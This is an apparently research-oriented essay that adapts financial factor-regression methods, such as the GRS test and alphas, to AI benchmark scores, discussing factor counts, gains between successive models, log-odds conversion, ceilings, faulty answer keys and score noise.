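Even the best structure leaves a lot unexplained. After accounting for all the factors, Hardy and colleagues still found pairs of questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong together. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. Some of this unexplained correlation may arise because many models are variants of the same few originals. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to which questions belong together.

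A four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, released in September 2026, includes human test-takers as well as AI models, from average people to committees of experts. It uses item response theory to estimate ability on four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering benchmarks. It predicts held-out scores far better than a single-axis model does, improving log-likelihood by about 1,000 with a standard error of 33.

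This result depends on strong assumptions because only 6% of the matrix's cells contain a score. Without those assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of axes. The runs produced the same set only after the developers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis and assumed that each new model would probably improve on its predecessor.

Including human test-takers also makes a single axis appear to fit worse. Most people find visual puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both groups. The large improvement is therefore good evidence that people and models differ in more than one way, but weaker evidence that models differ from each other along four axes.

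### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 specific |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance | 3 components |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 onwards | Parallel analysis | 1 component, perhaps 2 |
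| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Error on hidden scores | 2 factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 specific |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. The three factors from 2023 correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could represent what they share. The rotation also spread the variance over the three factors, which account for 33%, 31% and 17%. The gap between that 33% and the 80% for a first principal component is therefore not evidence that models had become more alike.

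The stopping rule makes a larger difference. Kaiser's rule, which Maimon and colleagues combined with a target of 85% of the variance, keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single standardised benchmark. When there are few models, noise alone can produce such components. Suppose that one factor explained half the variance of each of 44 tasks and the rest was independent noise. With 60 models, a standard formula for random matrices implies that about seven more components would pass Kaiser's rule, giving a total of eight when only one factor exists. The number eight is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the eight skills are not necessarily noise, since Maimon and colleagues found that their structure held up when they changed the tasks and models.

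Parallel analysis can also find too few factors when one factor dominates. With 10 standardised benchmarks, the total variance is 10, so a factor that explains 75% of it leaves 2.5 for everything else. In random data for 156 models, the second-largest component has a variance of about 1.3. The usual form of parallel analysis would therefore count a second component only if it captured about half of the remaining variance. So the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found is compatible with several smaller ones. This may also be why Ilić and Gignac got one factor from parallel analysis and then needed a second to fit their data.

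Another way to choose the number of factors is to test how well they predict hidden scores. An additional factor improves these predictions only if there are enough known scores to estimate it accurately. In a matrix that is three-quarters empty, the data can support only two factors, though more may exist.

The choice of benchmarks largely determines which factors can appear. The language-modelling factor found in 2023 came mainly from tests of next-word prediction, which later studies mostly left out. Adding several similar tests can create a factor or enlarge an existing one, as the near-identical knowledge tests from MMLU probably did. Burnell et al. and Ruan et al. both caution that their results depend on the tests they included.

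The share of variance that a general factor explains also depends on how widely the models range in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor explains 80% of the variance in a broad set of models. In a narrower set, where general capability has half the standard deviation but everything else varies as before, the variance due to the factor falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and the factor's share drops to 50%. Ruan and colleagues included small and large models from 21 families, so we would expect the first component to explain a high share.

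Differences in model size account for much of that range. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for parameter count. When he included size as a separate variable, that factor disappeared and the remaining ones were easier to interpret. Researchers still dispute what a dominant factor means, but its share of the variance depends on how widely the sampled models differ in size.

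Missing scores add further uncertainty. Ruan and colleagues filled in less than 1% of their scores. For its PCA, Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. Such estimates make models look more alike than they may be and can introduce correlations of their own. A parallel analysis of such data is fair only if the random data have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

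### Is there a population of AI models?

Zhou et al. (2025), who developed the ADeLe evaluation method, have a more basic objection to factor analysis. Psychologists studying human abilities can give a wide range of tests to people from a large, slowly changing population. AI evaluation lacks both a stable population and sufficiently diverse tests, so a factor may describe only the models and benchmarks that happened to be in the data.

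Kearns gives two reasons why the factors a study finds may depend on which models it includes. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, so the models outsiders can study are not a representative sample. New models also replace old ones so quickly that a factor found in one year's models may be absent from the next year's.

ADeLe avoids the problem by fixing 18 dimensions in advance, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. A language model uses written rubrics to grade how much of each dimension a question demands. A tested model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change this value, but it can change every result of a factor analysis.

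We can check whether a factor is stable across groups of models, and the dominant one has been stable so far. It appeared in base models from before 2024, in thousands of variants on a public leaderboard and in the leading models of 2026. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out a group of newer models and predicted their scores from the older ones, two factors again worked best. But few of the smaller factors recur from one study to the next.

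The population also changes in finance, as companies are founded, merge and go bankrupt. Fama and French dealt with this by sorting the surviving companies again every June. Their factors describe how stock returns moved together over a particular period, even though the set of companies changed. A capability factor can be useful in the same limited way, by describing how benchmark scores varied together over a particular period.

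ADeLe fixes its 18 dimensions in advance, but that doesn't show how many of them vary independently. If models that do well on one dimension also do well on the other 17, a few factors will still summarise the results. ADeLe describes what a task demands, while factor analysis identifies which abilities rise and fall together.

The complaint about diversity is harder to answer. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten AI models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so it mostly measured what those benchmarks already cover. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles, although only six models had scores on both. These figures are rough because so few models were tested, but they suggest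 that the usual benchmarks may miss abilities that a more varied set would measure.

### The averages

All these studies examine how benchmark scores move together, but none tests whether the factors explain the average scores. PCA and factor analysis leave out the averages. Item response theory keeps them but gives each question its own difficulty, which can take whatever value fits the data. In factor-regression terms, every benchmark gets a free intercept, and none of the studies tests whether the benchmark's loadings could explain it.

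These methods set aside each benchmark's average score, and the averages are a large part of the data. Hardy and colleagues found that differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in leaderboard scores, more than any other source. They treat these differences as a nuisance to control for, since some benchmarks are harder than others. In a test of intercepts, the differences are what needs explaining, but only if they reflect more than how difficult the designers chose to make each benchmark.

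## Choosing what stands for a return, a period and a factor

A factor regression needs a quantity to explain, repeated observations of it, and a factor. In finance, the quantity is a portfolio's excess return, the observations are monthly, and the factors are returns on portfolios such as SMB. Benchmark data offer several candidates for each, and the choice determines what an intercept of zero means. Some choices make a zero intercept a claim we already know is false, so the test is useful only with choices that make it an open question about AI progress.

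### Why finance expects zero

In an asset pricing model, each unit of exposure to a traded factor earns the factor's average excess return, so alpha should be zero. Cochrane's *Asset Pricing* describes this as the model's only implication for the data.

Trading also pushes alphas towards zero. If a portfolio has an alpha of 0.2% a month, an investor who hedges away its factor risk still earns 0.2% a month on average. This attracts other investors, whose buying raises the price and lowers later returns until little of the alpha remains. Massacci, Sarno and colleagues (2025), in *A General Randomized Test for Alpha*, mention rigidities that can stall this process by keeping prices away from their fair values. They also point out that a missing factor or a non-linear relationship produces alphas.

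Nobody can buy progress in coding and sell progress in mathematics short, so trading doesn't push the intercepts in benchmark regressions toward zero. For a zero intercept to be meaningful, the reason has to come from how benchmarks measure capability. The table shows four ways to set up the regression.

| Quantity to explain | One observation | Factor | What the intercept measures |
|---|---|---|---|
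| A benchmark's scores | A model | General capability | How easy the benchmark is |
| A benchmark's scores minus a reference model's score | A model | Capability relative to the reference model | The reference model's own quirks |
| A model's scores | A benchmark | Average score of all models | The model's all-round advantage |
| A benchmark's gains | The step from a model to its successor | Gain in a composite | Progress beyond what general progress predicts |

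### Score levels

The simplest layout keeps the score matrix as it is, with each benchmark standing for a portfolio and each AI model for a month. The invented scores for models A to D had this layout, and the knowledge benchmark's intercept of 40 was hard to interpret because the capability scale had no natural zero.

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows exactly what such an intercept contains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a capability C for each of 179 models, and a difficulty D and a slope b for each of 38 benchmarks. In their equation, the log-odds score (the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong) is

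b(C − D) = −bD + bC

The loading is b and the intercept is −bD, so a benchmark has a zero intercept only if its difficulty, D, is zero. But the zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix it by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

Letting the data choose the zero point would not fix this layout, because some zero point makes all the intercepts vanish only if every benchmark is equally difficult. Designers write new tests because models have become too good at the old ones, so difficulty varies. A GRS test on score levels would therefore reject with any reasonable amount of data, and the rejection would show only that some benchmarks are harder than others.

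### Scores relative to a reference model

Finance subtracts the Treasury bill return from every portfolio's return. An obvious next step is to treat one model, say GPT-4, as "riskless" and subtract its scores from every other model's. This cancels the difficulty of each benchmark but introduces a new problem, which the following algebra (derived for this purpose) makes precise.

Let model *i* have the log-odds score aⱼ + bⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ on benchmark *j*, and give the reference model the number 0. The difference between the two scores is

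bⱼ(fᵢ − f₀) − e₀ⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The easiness aⱼ cancels out, but the reference model's residual, e₀ⱼ, is subtracted from every row of the column, and a regression absorbs any constant into the intercept. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. If a Claude model with this pattern were the reference, all other models would appear to have a negative alpha in coding and a positive one on GeoBench.

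To find the effect on the GRS statistic, let Σ be the true covariance matrix of the residuals and let θ² = m′V⁻¹m be the squared Sharpe ratio of the factor, with the factor measured relative to the reference model.

1. If the intercepts were truly zero, their estimates would scatter around zero with covariance Σ(1 + θ²)/T. The GRS statistic measures the estimates against this scatter.
2. The intercepts are really −e₀. If the reference model is a typical model, its residuals are one more draw with covariance Σ, independent of the others. The estimates therefore scatter with covariance Σ + Σ(1 + θ²)/T.
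3. The second covariance is 1 + T/(1 + θ²) times the first. The statistic is quadratic in the intercepts, so it equals an ordinary F variable multiplied by this number.

An ordinary F variable averages about 1, so the statistic averages about 1 + T/(1 + θ²) even when the factor model holds exactly. Sentana shows that the statistic follows a non-central F distribution when the intercepts are fixed and non-zero. Averaging that distribution's mean over possible reference models gives the same value.

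Suppose we test one factor using 60 models, ten benchmarks and a weak reference model, with the other models' capabilities averaging two standard deviations above the reference. Then θ² is 4 and the statistic averages about 13, while the 5% cut-off is about 2.0. The test would reject a true factor model more than 99 times in 100. With a reference of average capability, θ² is zero and the statistic averages 61. Adding more models increases the inflation because each is compared with the same reference. Averaging several reference models reduces it slowly. With R of them, separate from the 60, the multiplier is 1 + T/(R(1 + θ²)), so a dozen weak references would still double the statistic.

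Dividing the statistic by the multiplier restores a valid test, but of a different hypothesis, that the reference model's profile of strengths and weaknesses is typical. Finance has a milder version of this issue. Fama and French noted that zero intercepts in excess returns are a stringent standard, because the factor model must explain the Treasury bill rate as well as the returns on stocks and bonds. The issue is milder there because a Treasury bill has almost no residual of its own and its return is observed anew each month, whereas an AI model has one fixed set of quirks.

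### Models in the place of portfolios

The table of scores can also be transposed, so that each AI model is an asset, each benchmark is a period, and the average score of all models on a benchmark is the market return. A model with a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0.5 would beat the average by 0.5 in log-odds on both hard and easy benchmarks.

This intercept resembles the alpha of an investment fund, which Massacci and colleagues note can reflect the skill of its manager. It is a reasonable way to describe a model, but the null hypothesis that it is zero for every model would mean that no model has an all-round advantage over another with the same loading. Developers spend billions of dollars to gain such an advantage, so competition among them creates these intercepts, whereas competition among investors removes financial alphas. Rejecting the null would show only that some models are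 better than others, not whether a few capabilities account for progress on the benchmarks.

### Gains from one model to the next

The layout that works best uses gains, where a gain is the change in log-odds score on one benchmark from a model to its successor in the same developer's line. If both models follow the equation above, the benchmark's easiness cancels out, and the gain equals the loading times the change in general capability, plus the change in residuals. Gains don't depend on a fixed reference model, because each model is compared with its predecessor.

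A gain also has a natural zero, which means that the successor did no better than the model it replaced. Shifting the capability scale doesn't change gains, and stretching it doesn't change the intercept, because doubling every capability halves the loadings.

The factor is the gain in a composite, a weighted average of benchmarks. As an invented example, suppose a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.8 and the composite gains 0.4 on average from one model to the next. General progress then predicts an average coding gain of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the observed average is 0.52, alpha is the remaining 0.20. An extra 0.20 would lift a model from 50% to 55% correct. Over five successive releases, it would add up to 1.0, enough to go from 50% to 73%.

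The null hypothesis is that, on every benchmark, the average gain from a model to its successor equals the benchmark's loading times the average gain in the composite. With several composites, the predicted average gain is the sum of each loading times the corresponding composite's average gain.

Competition is the reason to expect zero alpha in finance, but for benchmarks the reason would be a constant relationship between scores and general capability. If that relationship never changed, models could improve on a benchmark only by becoming more capable in general. A positive alpha means that the relationship has drifted, so a new model scores higher than an equally capable old one would have. Psychologists call the absence of such drift measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that invariance can't be assumed between language models, because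 developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. The hypothesis of zero alpha could therefore easily be false, which makes it worth testing.

Intelligence researchers have tested nearly the same hypothesis on people. Average IQ scores rose through the twentieth century, and researchers have long debated whether scores on each part of the test rose in proportion to its loading on general ability. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) studied 1,187 children who took three versions of a standard IQ test between 1957 and 1999. General ability rose by about 3.1 IQ points a decade, but scores on eight of the 11 subtests changed by more or less than their loadings implied. Scores improved more on several of the picture and puzzle tasks and less on vocabulary and general information. The significant deviations associated with birth year alone ranged from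 1.1 to 3.25 points a decade, so some were as large as the rise in general ability. The single-factor model fitted poorly, and the researchers tested each subtest separately rather than testing all the deviations jointly. Even so, their result makes exact proportionality a doubtful default assumption for AI models.

The nearest test on AI is *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the ability of 66 models on easy and medium programming problems, then checked whether models released since September 2024 did better on hard ones than that ability predicted. They did, by about 0.40 in log-odds, which is the difference between solving 18% and 25% of the hard problems. The estimate shrinks by two-thirds without OpenAI's models, but a comparison within the four developers that had models on both sides of the date gave 0.52.

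Meng and colleagues' estimate of alpha also depends closely on the loading. They could not estimate the two together, because the answer changed sign with the starting values of the calculation, so they fixed the loading of hard problems instead. Alpha is 0.40 with a loading of 1.00, 0.74 with 0.83, and 1.35 with 0.55. These figures imply that ability rose by about 2 in log-odds between the older and newer models, so an error of 0.1 in the loading shifts alpha by about 0.2. A comparison of two eras contains only one large step in ability, which a higher loading or a positive alpha can explain almost equally well. A regression on many gains can separate the two because the steps differ in size. It estimates the loading from how much more the benchmark gains when the composite gains more, and alpha from the part of the benchmark's average gain that the loading doesn't explain.

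### What counts as one observation

The table shows real gains from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which gave four successive OpenAI models the same 615 questions. The last two columns are calculated by treating the published scores as shares of questions answered correctly, although the scores include partial credit.

| Model | Score (%) | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
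| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9 | 0.57 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 1.92 | 0.19 |

A line of four models gives three gains, so the regression has to pool lines from several developers to get enough observations. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts in scientific reasoning, followed three lines with three, three and four versions, which would give seven gains. Each gain needs scores for both models on the same benchmark, but *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that the reported benchmarks can change from version to version even within one family.

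Comparing models within one developer's line has a clear advantage over comparing, say, each month's best model with the previous month's. If a developer's models are always a little better at coding than their general capability suggests, that strength is in both scores and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If the best model changed from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, the monthly comparison would count the difference between the two companies as progress.

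Some gains are negative, and they belong in the data just as bad months belong in a return series. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7. *AutoLab* (2026), which tests models on long research and engineering tasks, compared four pairs of old and new models. Three of the new models scored higher, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.09 lower than its predecessor on a scale where its best category score was 0.88. Even MiMo v2.5 Pro, one of the three that improved, got better at developing models but worse at programming graphics chips, and a benchmark-level residual has to absorb this kind of unevenness.

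Releases also come at irregular intervals, unlike months. Under the null, this doesn't bias the intercept, because a longer gap brings a larger gain in the composite and a proportionally larger predicted gain. But it does make the residuals more variable after long gaps, which violates the assumption that their covariance matrix is constant.

Pooling also has a drawback, because it gives a benchmark the same loading for every developer's models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that each extra point on SWE-bench Verified went with 1.15 extra points on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond for Google's models, but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. These slopes are rough, since each developer has only four to ten models. If the difference is real, unequal loadings could show up as an alpha in a pooled regression.

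### Overlapping gains

The main statistical defect of this layout is that neighbouring gains share a model's score. GPT-4.1's score of 80.7% ends one gain and starts the next. If luck raised that score, the first gain is too high and the second is too low by the same amount. The GRS test assumes independent observations, but this shared error makes neighbouring gains negatively correlated.

If a line has n + 1 models and each log-odds score has independent test noise of variance σ², adding up the n gains cancels the noise from every model except the first and last. The average gain therefore has a noise variance of 2σ²/n². The ordinary formula treats the gains as independent, each with noise variance 2σ², and gives 2σ²/n, which is too large by a factor of n. For several lines of equal length, the factor is still the number of gains per line, so adding more developers doesn't remove the error.

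The residuals contain lasting changes as well as temporary noise. If a developer permanently improves its coding data, the improvement raises one gain and stays in all later scores, so later gains don't cancel it. If lasting changes and noise each make up half the residual variance, and each line has four gains, the ordinary formula overstates the standard error of the average by 26%.

Amin's results contain deviations that look temporary and one that looks lasting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond than its coding score predicted, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher. Amin counts three such swings at Anthropic, each reversed within one release. DeepSeek's models moved from 11.2 points above the prediction to 4.7 below it over four releases, without reversing. The Anthropic swings are weaker evidence of temporary deviations because Sonnet and Opus are different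 tiers of model, which would be separate lines in a careful data set.

The ordinary formula always overstates the error of the average gain, but the net effect on the GRS test can go either way. An overstated error makes the GRS statistic too small, so the test would miss some real alphas. But alpha is the average gain minus the loading times the composite's average gain, and errors in the loading don't cancel along a line. If the composite's gains also alternate between too high and too low, the formula may even understate the loading's error.

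One fix is to use only every second gain, from the first model to the second, from the third to the fourth, and so on, so that no two gains share a model. This makes the observations independent but discards about half of them. A version of the generalised method of moments that allows for dependence between periods keeps all the gains but needs a large sample. A bootstrap that draws whole lines at random, rather than single gains, can also keep them all if there are enough lines.

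### The Sharpe ratio of gains

For a benchmark, the Sharpe ratio is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. It measures how reliably the benchmark registers progress. In the business example, the average gain is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the ratio is about 1.5, though three gains are far too few for a good estimate. If gains were normally distributed, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that a model outscores its predecessor 93% of the time. Under the same assumption, the American stock market's monthly ratio of 0.12 would mean that stocks beat Treasury bills in 55% of months.

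When applied to gains, the GRS test compares Sharpe ratios to test whether some other weighting of the benchmarks would register progress more reliably than the composite does. If all alphas are zero, no reweighting can do better, except by chance in the sample.

Medical researchers face the same problem, except that they want to detect decline instead of progress. In *Optimal composite scores for longitudinal clinical trials*, Ard, Raghavan and Edland (2015) looked for the combination of three cognitive tests whose average change is largest relative to its uncertainty. Their weights are an inverse covariance matrix times the average changes, which is also the formula for the best portfolio. For a two-year trial with patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, the best combination needed about 20% fewer patients than the best single test. The required number of patients is inversely proportional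 to the squared Sharpe ratio, so the combination's squared ratio is about 25% higher. They warn that a simple average can do worse than one of the tests in it.

Some of the weights that give the best ratio can be negative, even for a test on which everyone improves, because subtracting that test cancels noise it shares with the others. A negative weight on a benchmark only requires subtraction, with no short selling to pay for, so anyone can achieve the best ratio. The combination with the best ratio may still not be the best measure of capability, since a benchmark that developers train for would also show large and steady gains.

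In the coding example, suppose the composite's gains have an average and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its Sharpe ratio is 1. Suppose also that the coding benchmark, which is not part of the composite, has a residual standard deviation of 0.4. Its alpha of 0.20 then adds (0.20/0.4)² = 0.25 to the squared Sharpe ratio. The best index gives 55% of its weight to the composite and 45% to the coding benchmark, and its Sharpe ratio is √1.25, or 1.12. If gains are normally distributed, the share of successors that register as an improvement would rise from 84% to 87%.

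For this one benchmark, and ignoring the overlap, the GRS statistic is (T − 2) × 0.25/(1 + 1²). With 30 gains, the statistic is 3.5, below the 5% cut-off of 4.2. It reaches significance at about 36 gains. The term 1 + 1² halves the statistic here, though it hardly matters for monthly stock returns. Nearly every new model improves on the last, so the data contain little direct evidence of what a benchmark would do if general progress stopped.

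## Putting scores on a common scale: guessing, ceilings and noise

Each gain is a difference between two log-odds scores, so its size depends on how the published percentages are converted. Careless conversion can produce alphas, and even factors, unrelated to capability.

### From a percentage to a log-odds score

On a benchmark of four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If s is the score as a share and c is the guessing rate, the corrected share is

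p = (s − c)/(1 − c)

Subtracting c sets the score expected from guessing alone to 0, and dividing by 1 − c restores the maximum to 1. With c = 0.25, a score of 62.5% becomes 0.375/0.75, or 50%. For open-ended questions, c is close to zero, so the correction changes almost nothing.

The log-odds score is then

L = ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds of a right answer are 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

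The formula has no finite value at 0 or 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one before calculating the share, so that k right answers out of n become (k + ½)/(n + 1). A perfect score on 41 open questions then gives a log-odds score of 4.4, and a perfect score on 198 gives 6.0. This difference reflects only the length of the test, so the fix is acceptable for an occasional perfect score but not for a benchmark on which many models have perfect scores.

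Scores at the bottom of the scale have a similar problem. A model that scores 24% on a four-option test has a corrected share below zero, and we know only that it did no better than chance. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models' scores on them lie on the flat, low end of the curve.

### How raw percentages create false alphas

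A gain of 1 in log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this affects a factor regression. The composite and the hard benchmark improve by the same amount in log-odds at every release, but the composite starts at 50% and the hard benchmark at 1.8%.

| Model | Composite (%) | Hard benchmark (%) | Log-odds gain on both |
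|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1.8 | |
| 2 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 95.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 1.0 |

In log-odds, the hard benchmark has a loading of 1 and an alpha of zero, with no residuals. A regression on the gains in percentage points gives a loading of −0.73 and an alpha of 20.8 points per release. It looks as if scores on the hard benchmark rise for reasons unrelated to general progress, and rise most when general progress is slow. Adding more developers whose models follow the same path wouldn't change either number.

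The regression goes wrong because it allows each benchmark only one loading, but the loading in percentage points changes as models improve. Near 50%, a score rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of log-odds, and near 95% the rate is less than 5.

Converting the composite but leaving the benchmark in percentages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a benchmark starts at 50% and follows general capability exactly over six releases, with log-odds gains that alternate between 0.5 and 1. Its alpha is +4.1 points if the smaller gain comes first and −4.1 points if the larger one does.

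### Ceilings

Log-odds can stretch the top of the scale, but they can't recover differences between models that a benchmark no longer measures. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close to tell apart. Benchmarks got this rating if the gap between the best and fifth-best model was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

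The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated those errors. They used the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. On a test of 198 questions with top scores near 90%, a gap of 7 points would then count as high saturation, while the limit would be about 2 points with the full number of questions. When they tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

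Their index is also high when the top models cluster at 60%. Such clustering is harmless for the log-odds conversion, which causes problems only near the limits of the score range.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. It went from near the floor to near the ceiling in 14 months, a rise of about 6.6 units of log-odds. Near the ceiling, a single problem has a large effect on the log-odds score. The benchmark has 41 private problems, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers, so one more mistake would have lowered the log-odds score by 0.7.

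GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 97.6%, solved only 2 of 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set that asks for formal proofs of open problems. The model still had much room to improve at mathematics, but Tier 4 could no longer measure that improvement.

### Wrong answer keys

The true ceiling is often below 100%, because a model that answers correctly loses the point when the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. If a correct answer never matches a faulty key, the ceiling for the 99 questions is about 84%.

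Even benchmarks written by leading specialists contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If no correct answer to those 19 could have earned a point, the original ceiling was 62%. The July 2025 and September 2026 scores therefore come from different versions of the test, and a careful data set would treat the two versions as separate benchmarks.

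With a known ceiling d, the corrected share becomes

p = (s − c)/(d − c)

Suppose a model improves from 70% to 80% on open questions. With a ceiling of 100%, its log-odds gain is 0.54. If faulty answer keys lower the ceiling to 84%, the gain is 1.39. Ignoring the faulty keys would therefore hide more than half of the progress, which would appear in the regression as a low loading, a negative alpha or both.

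An audit is the best way to find d, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate. With 16 errors in 99 questions, the ceiling is known only to within about 7 points either way, so a model at 80% could be close to it or well below. A model may score above the estimated ceiling by reproducing the answer key's errors, which would suggest that the key had leaked into its training data.

Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a rough stand-in for the ceiling, which avoids the need for an audit but doesn't work for log-odds, because the best model gets a corrected share of 100% and an infinite score. A plateau can also have other causes. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that ambiguous tasks have no fully determined right answer, so no model can be perfectly reliable on them. He points out that the top scores on most writing benchmarks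 cluster well below the maximum, while those on saturated mathematics benchmarks are nearly perfect. This fits his theory, but another possible explanation is that today's models share a weakness in writing that later ones will overcome.

### Treating top scores as censored

A more cautious approach is to record a very high score only as a lower bound, which statisticians call a *censored* observation. For example, we could enter every score above 95% of the ceiling as "a log-odds score of at least 2.9". The estimation then uses the probability that the true value lies above 2.9, rather than an exact value.

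The GRS formula needs a number for every gain, so censored data require a likelihood-based test or a bootstrap, and the exact F distribution no longer applies. If the scores of a model and its successor are both censored, we can't tell how much the successor gained.

We could instead drop every gain that starts from a score above the cut-off, but this biases the results. Models near the cut-off that scored low by chance stay in the data, and their successors' gains look too large. It is safer to stop using a benchmark once the composite passes a chosen level, provided the benchmark isn't part of that composite. Luck on the benchmark then doesn't affect which gains remain.

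### A false factor that sorts benchmarks by difficulty

Ceilings and floors can also create a false second factor. In an invented example, five models have scores that depend on a single ability, with no noise. They score 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8% on each of two easy benchmarks and, in the same order, 0.2%, 1.8%, 12%, 50% and 88% on each of two hard ones.

The easy benchmarks separate the weaker models from each other and the hard ones separate the stronger models, so the correlation between an easy and a hard benchmark is only 0.74. A principal component analysis finds a second component that explains 13% of the variance, with positive weights on the easy benchmarks and negative weights on the hard ones. This component disappears in log-odds, where all the correlations are 1, so it would be a mistake to interpret it as "basic knowledge versus deep reasoning".

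If a plot of the second component against the first forms an arch, the second component is probably a false factor of this kind, an effect of the scale. When the scale causes the arch, the middle model has the highest value on the second component because it has nearly solved the easy benchmarks and barely started on the hard ones. The weakest and strongest models have the lowest values.

Psychologists met this problem long ago. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* discusses a test of pitch discrimination in which Guilford had found three factors. Ferguson argued that differences in difficulty appear as additional factors, so Guilford's three factors may have reflected three levels of difficulty within one ability.

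Schweizer and Reiß (2019), in *On the Contextual Conditions Driving a Difficulty Factor*, simulated test answers that depended on one underlying source. A broad spread of difficulties alone did not produce a difficulty factor, but one could appear when the questions formed two groups, one very easy and one very hard. Benchmark collections can easily have this split, with old tests near the ceiling and new ones near the floor.

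Statistical corrections don't always remove false factors. *Validation of the Parental Playfulness Questionnaire in a Russian sample* describes an analysis of 444 people's answers using correlations designed for scales with a few fixed steps. Parallel analysis still suggested three factors, one of which grouped the questions on which most people had chosen the top answers. For benchmarks, converting scores to log-odds removes the false factor only if the guessing rates and ceilings used in the conversion are correct.

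Using gains doesn't avoid the problem. In the table of five successive models above, the composite's percentage-point gains have a correlation of −0.58 with the hard benchmark's, even though the two have identical gains in log-odds.

### Noise in the scores

A portfolio's monthly return is calculated from recorded prices, so investors observe it almost without error. It also has no upper limit. A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and running the same model again may give a different score.

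If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the share changes the log-odds score by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the log-odds score:

SE ≈ 1/√(n p(1 − p))

For 198 questions, the number in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the errors are as follows:

| Share right | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in log-odds |
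|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 0.51 |

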